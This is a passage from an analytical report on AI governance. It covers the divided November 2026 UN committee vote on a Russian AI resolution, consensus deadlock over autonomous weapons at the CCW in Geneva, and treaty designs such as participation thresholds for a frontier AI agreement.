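The objection came too late to have much effect. The Assembly can create UN bodies by majority, and the panel went to work.

### The Russian text of November 2026

The General Assembly opened its new session in September 2026. Its president, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the annual debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

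Russia then put forward a draft in the Second Committee, the economic and financial committee on which all 193 members sit. Only Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported, citing the news agency TASS. China, whose own text had attracted more than 140 co-sponsors in 2024, voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it.

The draft had 13 paragraphs. It affirmed that the UN should bring countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI in development, and it supported the scientific panel and the global dialogue (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). One clause required respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to the newspaper Kommersant. The American resolution of 2024 used much the same phrase.

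Delegations explained their votes as follows, mostly in EconoTimes' account of the meeting:

| State | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Sponsor | The text creates no duplicate processes |
| Cuba | Spoke for a larger role for developing countries | They need a real part in creating AI, using it and setting its rules |
| Mexico | Yes | Wants respect for the mandates the Assembly gave the panel and the dialogue |
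| Zambia | Abstained | No secured resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | The text departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process before governments have discussed its substance |
| United States | Against | The text favours particular technologies and approaches |
| United Kingdom | Against | The need for a vote shows there is no consensus |
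| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave Russian media a more political account. He said the supporters were countries that wanted to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them, and that Western governments had used pretexts to oppose an apolitical text (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). According to the state broadcaster Vesti, the sponsors wanted to widen developing countries' access to the technology and prevent selected states or companies from monopolizing it.

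The opponents voted no for different reasons. The United States thinks the panel and the dialogue should not exist. The EU had welcomed both and voted for the panel's members in February, but it opposed this text, which supported them, because it objected to how Russia was going about it. Russia's sponsorship probably also counted against the text, given the war in Ukraine. If all 27 EU states voted no, as seems likely, they cast almost half of the 57 no votes. Had they abstained, the result would have been 79 to 30.

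The EU's complaint about process has some merit. The Assembly had already settled the terms of the panel and the dialogue in negotiations open to every member. A second text on the same subject, sponsored by five states and pushed through by a majority, gives governments another chance to change those terms, and Mexico's plea for the existing mandates suggests that some supporters worried about this too. But nobody publicly identified a paragraph that would change anything. Russia's conduct was inconsistent. In September its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that any dialogue on AI must proceed by consensus, but two months later Russia passed its own text over 57 objections.

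### The date and the number of abstentions

Reports differ on when the vote took place and how many states abstained. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, says it took place on 25 November with 47 abstentions. Russian media report 42.

The vote must have taken place on 24 November, New York time. Vesti's story is timestamped 6:31 a.m. Moscow time on 25 November, which was 10:31 p.m. on the 24th in New York. The UN's release is dated 25 November.

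The UN's figure of 47 abstentions is better than the figure of 42 in Russian reports. With 47 abstentions, 183 states took part in the AI vote. The same number took part when the committee approved a text on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to 3 with 1 abstention, and 184 took part in its vote on a trade text. With 42 abstentions, the AI vote would have had five or six fewer participants than those votes. The Russian reports quote Chumakov or TASS, so they may all repeat one early count.

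The choice changes little. The yes side's share of the states taking part is 43% with 47 abstentions and 44% with 42.

### The same votes under other rules

Under the UN's rule, which ignores abstentions, both of 2026's votes were clear wins. Other rules would have separated them.

| | Panel members, February | Russian text, November |
|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 117, 2, 2 | 79, 57, 47 |
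| Cast no vote | 72 | 10 |
| Yes as a share of yes and no votes | 98% | 58% |
| Yes as a share of all states taking part | 97% | 43% |
| Yes as a share of all 193 members | 61% | 41% |
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes | Passes | Fails, 12 votes short |
| 55% of all members, as in Brussels (107 states) | Passes | Fails, 28 votes short |

If abstentions had counted against the Russian text, as they do under qualified majority voting in the Council of the EU, too few states would have supported it for it to pass. It would have done better on population, because China and India both voted yes and together have about 35% of the world's people.

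The 47 abstainers could also have defeated the text under the UN's own rule. If 22 of them had voted no, the committee would have tied at 79 and rejected it.

The reasons 72 states cast no vote in February are harder to determine. The Assembly usually makes appointments without a vote, as it did at the same meeting when it filled two seats on a UN inspection body, one of them with an American. Some delegations may have stayed away because they did not expect a vote. Attendance is also often low outside the main autumn session. In August 2025, for example, 59 states cast no vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States. Some states may have been unable to vote, because the UN Charter suspends the voting rights of members that owe two years of contributions. Others may have stayed away to avoid a recorded vote against the United States, but the figures do not show how many.

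### Why developing states abstain

The best comparison for the Russian text on AI is the resolution on international trade and development from the same session, a subject on which the Group of 77 usually sponsors the resolution. It passed by 134 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. At least 55 states that voted against the US position on trade therefore did not support Russia on AI. The Group of 77 was also divided. Even if all 79 votes for the Russian text had come from its members, more than 50 members would still have withheld support.

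Zambia gave the most concrete reason for abstaining, which was a lack of funding. The draft supported a dialogue that Zambia wants to join, but nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the 2027 meeting in New York. Voting yes would have endorsed a forum that might meet without those countries, while voting no would have suggested that Zambia opposed the dialogue. The complaint goes back to the bargain of August 2025, when the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue but not the fund.

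A shortage of diplomats may also lead to some abstentions and missed votes. In two meetings around 24 November, the Second Committee voted on 21 of 25 drafts (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) covers the first meeting). A ministry in a small country has to send instructions for each vote, and a delegate without any will probably abstain or not vote. Some countries also fail to vote as they intended. According to the UN General Assembly's record for 2025, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia later said they had meant to support a text they had not voted for.

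Many developing countries want things from both camps. China offers them AI training and technical resources, promotes open-source models in its *Xiong'an Vision* of October 2026, and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization focused on the Global South, as Mills describes. American companies make the most capable models, and the June order against Anthropic had shown that the US government could cut off foreigners' access to them. The EU is a large market and aid donor. A yes vote on the trade text put a state at odds with three governments, and a yes vote on the Russian text meant siding with Russia against the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan over a resolution that promised nothing new, so abstaining caused less offence.

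This explanation is an inference, since governments rarely admit to such motives in public. Having several partners also does not determine how a state will vote, because Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar have close ties to Western countries and still voted yes. Large states can perhaps risk annoying more of their partners.

States with doubts about how the text came about voted in different ways. Mexico voted yes and asked for respect for the existing mandates, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted no for reasons they called mainly procedural. Some of the 47 states that abstained may well have shared these doubts, since abstaining suits a state that agrees with the paragraphs but not with the sponsor's method. In the voting list, such an abstention looks the same as Zambia's.

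Zambia's government had a position and explained it, and so did Ukraine's in February, so these cases don't look much like Germany's abstentions over cabinet disputes. Abstaining at the UN has few consequences, so a state can use it to attach a complaint to a text that will pass anyway.

### A general habit of voting

The loss of consensus on AI partly reflects a wider loss of consensus in the Second Committee. At one meeting in November 2024 the committee approved 15 drafts, only one of them by vote (United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions including on Eradicating Rural Poverty*). In 2025 even a text on consumer product safety went to a vote, passing 171 to 2. US opposition to a wide range of UN texts accounts for much of the change, and an AI resolution in 2026 would probably have gone to a vote whoever had written it.

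The Russian text drew 57 no votes, and fewer than half of the states taking part voted for it. The texts on consumer safety, trade, dust storms and the AI panel each drew only two or three no votes, and nearly every other state accepted them. The February vote therefore mostly reflects the position of the United States, while the November vote shows a real division over who should lead the UN's work on AI.

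The vote on the Russian draft also counts against the prediction that shallow texts attract support. The draft required nothing of anyone, yet it received much less support than the panel resolution, which set up new bodies and cost money. States reacted to the draft's sponsor, timing and procedure, and its weak wording did not make up for those.

Routine voting may also weaken American influence over the text. When the Assembly aimed for consensus, drafters had a reason to change wording that Washington disliked. If the United States will vote no whatever the text contains, they lose that reason and can instead seek the votes of 97 other states, a majority of the membership, though Russia succeeded with fewer.

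The Assembly's plenary is due to consider the Russian text in December 2026. The same states will vote there, so the result will probably be similar to the committee's unless about half of the abstainers turn against the text. Opponents could also try to have the Assembly require a two-thirds majority, which the text missed in committee. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can set that requirement for a category of questions by simple majority. The 57 opponents would also need around half of the abstainers to win that vote.

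## Autonomous weapons: majority votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

Since 2023, the General Assembly in New York has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year by a large majority. In Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed the same weapons for more than a decade under a consensus rule that lets any one of them block a decision. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted for the latest General Assembly resolution. That November, Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" kept the CCW from starting work on a treaty. The two bodies differ in size, but they address the same subject and share most of their members, so the difference in results comes mainly from the consensus rule.

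### Four votes in New York

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on the resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
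| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Talks in New York open to every state |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | A call for the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations" |

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported the first committee result in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Support fell to 152 in December 2023, mostly because ten fewer states took part. A year later, support rose between that year's two votes because five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, added their names (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). Stop Killer Robots reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that the committee voted in favour again in 2026.

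Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the first resolution in committee, according to Computer Weekly. China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. At least four of these eight are major producers of military drones. By 2024 the only opponents were Belarus, North Korea and Russia.

Russia has opposed the resolutions from the start. The UN's verbatim record for 2023 shows that its delegate announced votes against the whole text and, separately, against four of its paragraphs. Russia does not object to discussing the weapons, and in October 2025 it told the First Committee that it welcomed the work of the CCW's expert group, according to a UN transcript. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block its decisions, but it cannot block a majority vote in the General Assembly.

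The United States voted yes in 2023 and no in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. India moved from no to yes over the same period. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. India probably had not changed its mind, and the sponsors had adjusted the text to suit it, although they had more than 150 votes without India's. This counts somewhat against the prediction that only the voting rule decides what a reluctant state can achieve. The sponsors may have accommodated India because it has a veto in Geneva.

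The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia and China as additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a clerical mistake, because Russia voted against the resolution and the list refers to a meeting other than the one where the Assembly voted.

The 2023 resolution would have failed under the EU's voting rule. China, India, Russia, Iran and Türkiye all withheld support, and together they have almost 40% of the world's population, more than enough to block an EU law. The 2025 resolution would probably have passed, because India had changed its vote by then.

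Support in New York held up as the resolutions called for more, from a report in 2023 to the prospect of negotiations in 2025. But a yes vote committed governments to little, because the Assembly was asking the CCW to act and placed no duty on its own members. The votes were also weak evidence of how many members wanted a treaty soon. Two months before the 2025 vote, only 42 states had declared they were ready to negotiate.

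### What the experts had agreed

In 2023 the CCW's parties told their expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether it would be binding (CCW (2025)). The group's Dutch chair collected the passages that delegates agreed on in a document known as the rolling text.

The December 2025 version of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. It begins with a warning that there is no consensus on any part until there is consensus on the whole text. A state could therefore accept a paragraph for months and still withdraw its agreement because it disliked another one.

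SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that most states in the 2025 talks wanted to delete the word "lethal" from the rolling text, but a few, among them China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it, and it stayed. This could considerably narrow the definition, since a government might argue that it excludes weapons designed to destroy equipment rather than to kill.

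Support for negotiations on the basis of this text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN record of what its chair told a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that it left open the possibility of a decision in November.

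### A conference without an agenda

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told the news agency IPS that the dispute concerned the EU's right to speak (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), citing Euronews, describes a wider objection to observers, including civil society groups. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so delegates met informally all week.

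Russia had also held up an expert meeting for two days in 2022, complaining of discriminatory barriers to its participation, until the Brazilian chair moved the talks to an informal format. Stop Killer Robots reports that this ended the recording and live streaming, and that Russia blocked a request to keep the stream running. Russian objections to observers also forced the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 into informal sessions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* called holding a whole meeting informally, as happened in 2023, unprecedented. The parties met formally in November 2025, but only for 31 minutes and without a general debate, because the meeting's Ugandan president had accepted the role on the understanding that it would be short (Reaching Critical Will).

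The procedural dispute also limits what outsiders can know about the 2026 talks, because once delegates work informally and behind closed doors, there is no official record of who asked for which change.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had asked for negotiations on a binding protocol, a treaty attached to the convention. The Guardian reported that they wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the one-year deadline had a dozen supporters, while a clear majority supported a slower proposal that would have set a 2028 deadline. Jurist cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument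 or were open to one.

Magnus Løvold, who followed the talks in Geneva, gives the most detailed account of how the majority's proposal changed. He works for Lex International, a group that promotes a treaty.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate, by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", mainly to clarify or codify existing law |
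| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that specifies existing law and develops new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
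| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The CCW's expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist.

By two in the morning, the supporters of a treaty had given up their most important demand, a protocol that would bind the states that ratified it. They had settled for an "instrument", which may be a treaty or a set of guidelines. Russia still objected. It conceded little because it could accept having no new rules, and each change the majority made brought the text closer to that outcome.

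The two changes made after 2 a.m. probably mattered less than the loss of the word "protocol". The convention's full title includes "prohibitions or restrictions", so deleting the similar phrase from the mandate does not stop the experts from proposing either. Thöni told AFP afterwards that the work should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

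The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding convention. But that mandate named a convention from the start. The Geneva mandate uses a vaguer verb and doesn't settle what the talks should produce, so a delegation that wants to delay can argue over both.

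### Who objected to what

Thöni said publicly that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was premature to develop "restrictive or prohibitive measures". EconoTimes reports that the United States supported further work by consensus towards a non-binding instrument. The EU wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open.

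All the more specific claims come from people who spoke to delegates or took part in closed sessions. Løvold writes that Russia "reportedly" objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Rauf also attributes the loss of the second phrase to Russia, and the Guardian blamed Russian objections for the collapse. These accounts are probably right about Russia because they agree with each other and with Zakharova's statement, although they may share some sources.

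The American role is less certain. Løvold says the United States and Russia together gradually weakened the text, but he doesn't attribute any single deletion to the United States. The United States had as much reason as Russia to replace "protocol" with "instrument", since it wanted a non-binding result. Nobody has published which delegation first proposed the change.

EconoTimes wrote that a public draft of the final report named no state as responsible for the deadlock. The draft recorded that the conference adopted a final declaration on 20 November, but the talks went on until the next morning. The draft is therefore weak evidence of what the conference decided, and it does not show how the conference reached its decisions.

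In New York, a government that opposes a resolution has to vote against it openly or conceal its opposition by abstaining. In Geneva, one objection is enough to block agreement, so other opponents can keep quiet once Russia has objected. The New York votes are therefore better evidence of how many states have doubts, while the Geneva drafts better show how much a single state can change a text.

### Whether Russia lacked instructions

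Løvold reports that delegates in the corridors thought Russia was playing a two-level game, using limits at home as leverage abroad. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of a treaty, but it would be quite ordinary for a delegate to claim this. A delegate without instructions can abstain in Brussels or New York, but in Geneva silence counts as consent, so the delegate has to object to be safe.

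The kind of constraint Putnam described exists only when a negotiator would accept more than some faction at home allows. Germany's ministers contradicted each other in public, but no similar disagreement has emerged in Russia. Zakharova's remark suggests that the Russian government as a whole did not want restrictions. If so, the delegation was carrying out government policy and had no domestic opponent to overcome.

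The timing also makes it unlikely that the instructions really had a gap. The CCW's parties had set the dates of the conference a year earlier, and before it opened, more than 70 governments had said they were ready to negotiate. So Moscow had months to decide how to answer a proposal that everybody expected.

The last change also came quickly. Russia refused "negotiate" at about 2:00 and allowed "elaborate" before 5:00, when it was not yet 7:00 in Moscow. The delegation may have woken someone who could approve the new wording. More likely it already had permission, because the parties had used "elaborate, by consensus" in the expert group's 2021 mandate. If so, the delegation did have instructions, and they limited what it could accept.

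Russia's complaints about procedure could be sincere. Rauf, giving his personal view, said that many delegations increasingly see the EU as a "disruptive actor" and as hypocritical, because it speaks often about Ukraine and little about Gaza. But Russia's stated objection has changed from barriers to participation, to observers, and then to speaking rights, while the effect on the talks has been similar each time. That pattern fits a wish to slow the CCW better than a single grievance.

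The next sessions could show whether Russia's delegation is really constrained by its instructions. A constrained delegation would normally ask for time to consult its capital, or accept a text provisionally until the capital approves it. It might also change its position if the majority offered a concession to the ministry holding it back, such as an exemption for automatic systems that protect ships against missiles. If Russia arrives in 2027 with new instructions, or responds to an offer like that, the delegation was probably telling the truth. If it still has no new instructions after a year to obtain them, the claim was a tactic. The answer matters to the majority because patience and concessions are worthwhile only if the constraint is real.

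### Existing law or new rules

Russia and the United States opposed a treaty for different reasons. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight wars, already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its 2024 working paper, in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

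Whatever the weapon, existing law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain, and to take precautions. A commander might launch a drone that will search an area for two hours and strike any vehicle that matches a profile. In Russia's view, the commander already breaks the law if nobody can judge beforehand what the drone is likely to hit.

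Most governments at the conference replied that these rules were not written with automated targeting in mind. The rules set no limits on the search area or the drone's flight time, and no standard for how well the commander must understand the profile. Each army decides these matters for itself, and a court would review its decisions only after an attack, if at all.

Russia's argument that existing law is sufficient would be stronger if it had accepted Friday's draft, which largely offered to write that law down. A state that holds this view loses little by specifying the law. It may fear that codification would be used to add restrictions, and the draft did allow new rules "where appropriate". But any state could have vetoed those rules later, so this fear explains a cautious negotiating position better than a refusal to negotiate.

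Governments can agree on voluntary norms faster than on a treaty and revise them as the technology changes. Such norms may also attract states that would never ratify a treaty. They suit a country that trusts its own armed forces to behave well, but they do less to restrain countries whose forces don't, because breaking a voluntary norm is not in itself illegal.

### A step forward or two more years

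In a press release, the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The Swiss government argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the result could be seen as a glass half full or half empty (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

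Comparing the expert group's last three mandates gives the Swiss some support. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) recorded the first mandate.

| Year | Mandate | What the group would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Proposals |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Parts of a text |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | A complete text, binding or not |

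Each mandate went further than the one before, even though the verb used in 2026 is the same as in 2021. An "instrument" has also become law before. In 2002 the CCW's parties told experts to negotiate an instrument on explosives left behind after wars, without calling it a treaty, and in 2003 they adopted a binding protocol.

The Red Cross said it "regrets" that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it disappointing and said the technology was racing ahead. According to the Associated Press, activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in a few places, though armies have not deployed them widely. These weapons could therefore become common during the two more years of talks.

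Campaigners have made the same complaint about each mandate. Stop Killer Robots said in 2021 that the outcome fell "shockingly short", and Reaching Critical Will wrote in 2023 that the caveats gave only an illusion of moving closer to negotiations. They have been right so far, since neither mandate led to negotiations. The Swiss defence depends on the third mandate ending differently, and the 2028 decision on the legal form will again need consensus.

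Still, both sides preferred this text to no agreement. The expert group's mandate was due to expire in 2026, and without a new one the CCW would have had no forum for the subject. Russia could accept an instrument of uncertain status more easily than a treaty that other states wrote without it. The treaty's supporters kept the military powers in the talks, which mattered to governments such as India's that consider the CCW the right place for them. The result fits the prediction that consensus pulls a text towards the position of its least willing member, but Russia also softened its position slightly, from calling any restrictions premature to letting experts draft a document that might contain some.

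More than 150 states have voted for the resolutions in New York, and the General Assembly could set up its own treaty negotiations, where Russia would have one vote among 193. So far its members have instead asked the CCW to finish its work. Rauf expects the states that most want binding rules to look outside the CCW if it remains blocked, as governments have done with other weapons, and thinks much depends on what the experts produce by 2028.

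## Treaties made without the holdouts, and designs for a frontier AI agreement

Governments have negotiated outside blocked forums like the CCW before. Between 1997 and 2017 they wrote three weapons treaties without the main objectors, and in 1987 they wrote an environmental treaty that made staying out expensive. All four are in force, but some have changed states' conduct much more than others.

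### Three weapons treaties

The campaign against landmines also ran into the CCW's consensus rule. In 1996 the members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a total ban. They finished the Mine Ban Convention in Oslo, under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt the text. The United States wanted an exception for its mines in Korea, and when the others refused, it announced that it would not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out as well.

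Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. They could do so without the great powers because many of the mines were their own. But Russia mined large parts of Ukraine after its full-scale invasion in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have now left the convention because they were unwilling to give up a weapon that their most likely attacker had kept.

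The Arms Trade Treaty obliges governments to refuse arms exports that they know would be used in atrocities. Its negotiators at the UN worked by consensus, so Iran, North Korea and Syria were able to block the finished text in March 2013. Five days later the sponsors put the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The 23 abstentions, including those of China, India and Russia, did not affect the result. The sponsors could move quickly because the text was complete. If the CCW's experts produce a full instrument by 2028 and Russia blocks it, supporters could try taking it to the General Assembly too.

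China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. The United States, which accounts for over 40% of the world's arms exports, signed under Barack Obama in 2013 but never ratified. In 2019 the first Trump administration told the UN that it did not intend to join.

In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference that all the nuclear-armed states boycotted. The Netherlands, whose parliament had pushed the government to attend, cast the only vote against. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. Supporters hope the treaty will make the weapons less acceptable over time. Yet IPS reported that delegates at the 2026 review of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty scarcely acknowledged the 2017 treaty. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the size of the American and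 Russian arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A state outside it could have sold those chemicals to everyone else while benefiting from members' cuts. The negotiators included two clauses to prevent this.

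The entry-into-force clause required ratifications from at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so no government had to make cuts until most of the large users did too. The trade clause required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained them. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt.

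*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) took effect on 1 January 1989, and every UN member eventually joined. Some negotiators later said that its clause restricting trade with non-members was meant to bring in members, while others said that the main purpose was to stop factories moving to countries without limits on the substances. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note written for the plastics treaty talks, credits such clauses with both effects.

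Trade limits were only one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. The OECD also lists the protocol's financing mechanism among its innovations. Members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. The United States, one of the largest users of the chemicals, wanted the cuts from the start, and its officials estimated that they would pay for themselves even if no other country took part. The trade limits were therefore never needed to make the United States join.

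### Whose conduct has to change

| Treaty | Main states outside | States whose conduct had to change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | All armies that held mines | Partial |
| Arms Trade Treaty | US, Russia, India | Arms exporters | Large |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty | All nuclear-armed states | The same states | Complete |
| Montreal Protocol | None in the end | Makers and users of the chemicals | None |

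The treaties achieved most when the states that had to act had joined. A simple explanation is that a treaty binds only its members. But four cases cannot prove a rule, and these four also differ in other ways, such as whether substitutes were available.

Frontier AI looks most like the nuclear case. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers led by Konstantin Pilz found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15% was in China. Almost all leading developers are also based in those two countries. A treaty without them would not cover most frontier development.

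Countries without frontier AI developers have more leverage over holdouts than the signatories of the nuclear prohibition treaty do. A nuclear-armed state needs little from those signatories, whereas an American AI company needs chips made in Taiwan on Dutch machines, and customers in Europe and Asia. Like the Montreal Protocol's members, these countries therefore have something to withhold, but it is unclear whether they would use it against the United States.

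### Minimum-participation clauses

Most treaties take effect once a set number of states have ratified them. A well-chosen number can also give states a reason to join. Suppose five identical states consider a rule on testing AI models. Complying lowers a state's payoff by 10. Each state that complies also makes all five safer, which raises each one's payoff by 3, whether or not it has joined the treaty.

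| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for each state outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | No state outside |

All five states do best if they all join, but any one of them can save 10 by leaving and loses only 3 in safety, so none will join unless the treaty includes a further clause.

If the treaty takes effect only when four states have ratified it, and three already have, the fourth gets 0 by staying out and 2 by joining, so it joins. The fifth stays out and gains 12 without doing anything. If members also cut trade with outsiders, and this lowers the fifth state's payoff by more than 7, it does better by joining.

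A threshold of five also prevents free riding, because each state knows that the treaty fails without it. But the last state to ratify can then demand large concessions, since the other four stand to gain a total of 20. If that state's coalition government can't agree, all five get nothing. With a threshold of four, the others could go ahead without it.

When a treaty can't take effect without certain states, those states can bargain for concessions or block it. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by states that accounted for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out, only Russia's ratification could meet that threshold, and Russia ratified in 2004 after the EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify before it takes effect. Thirty years later it is still not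 in force, and the states that have not ratified include the United States and China.

A frontier AI treaty could take effect once the states that ratify it hold a set share of computing power, much as the Montreal Protocol required a set share of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances. On the 2025 shares, the United States could block any threshold above 25%, and China could block any above 85%. Montreal's two-thirds threshold would therefore make ratification by the United States necessary, but not by China. The United States would probably refuse to be bound before China, so the threshold would have to exceed 85%, and either country could then block the treaty. A threshold based on the number of states would avoid both vetoes, but the treaty could take effect without either country, as the nuclear weapons ban did without the nuclear-armed states.

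These percentages are rough because the study covered only part of the world's AI computing. They would also change if companies built more data centres elsewhere.

### American ratification

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which is 67 if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The 34 senators needed to block a treaty could all come from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7% of the country's population. In the Council of the EU, a blocking minority must represent more than 35% of the EU's population.

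The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. In 2010 it approved New START, a treaty with Russia on nuclear arms, by 71 votes to 26, after the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion to modernise the American arsenal. In Putnam's terms, the president had to enlarge his win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, after settling the terms abroad. A treaty limiting AI companies would probably also need an ordinary law to bind them, so the House of Representatives would have a say.

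Presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement on climate change. The United States has since left that agreement, rejoined and left again. According to Finke, no other state has withdrawn. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the North American trade agreement of 1993. This is easier than ratifying a treaty and gives the agreement more support at home than a president's signature alone.

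Requiring ratification makes an agreement harder to join but does little to stop a country from leaving. In 2002, George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, without a vote in Congress. The treaty let either side leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and each government judged for itself whether they had. A US commitment that took years to get through the Senate may therefore last only until the next president takes office.

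### A US-China core

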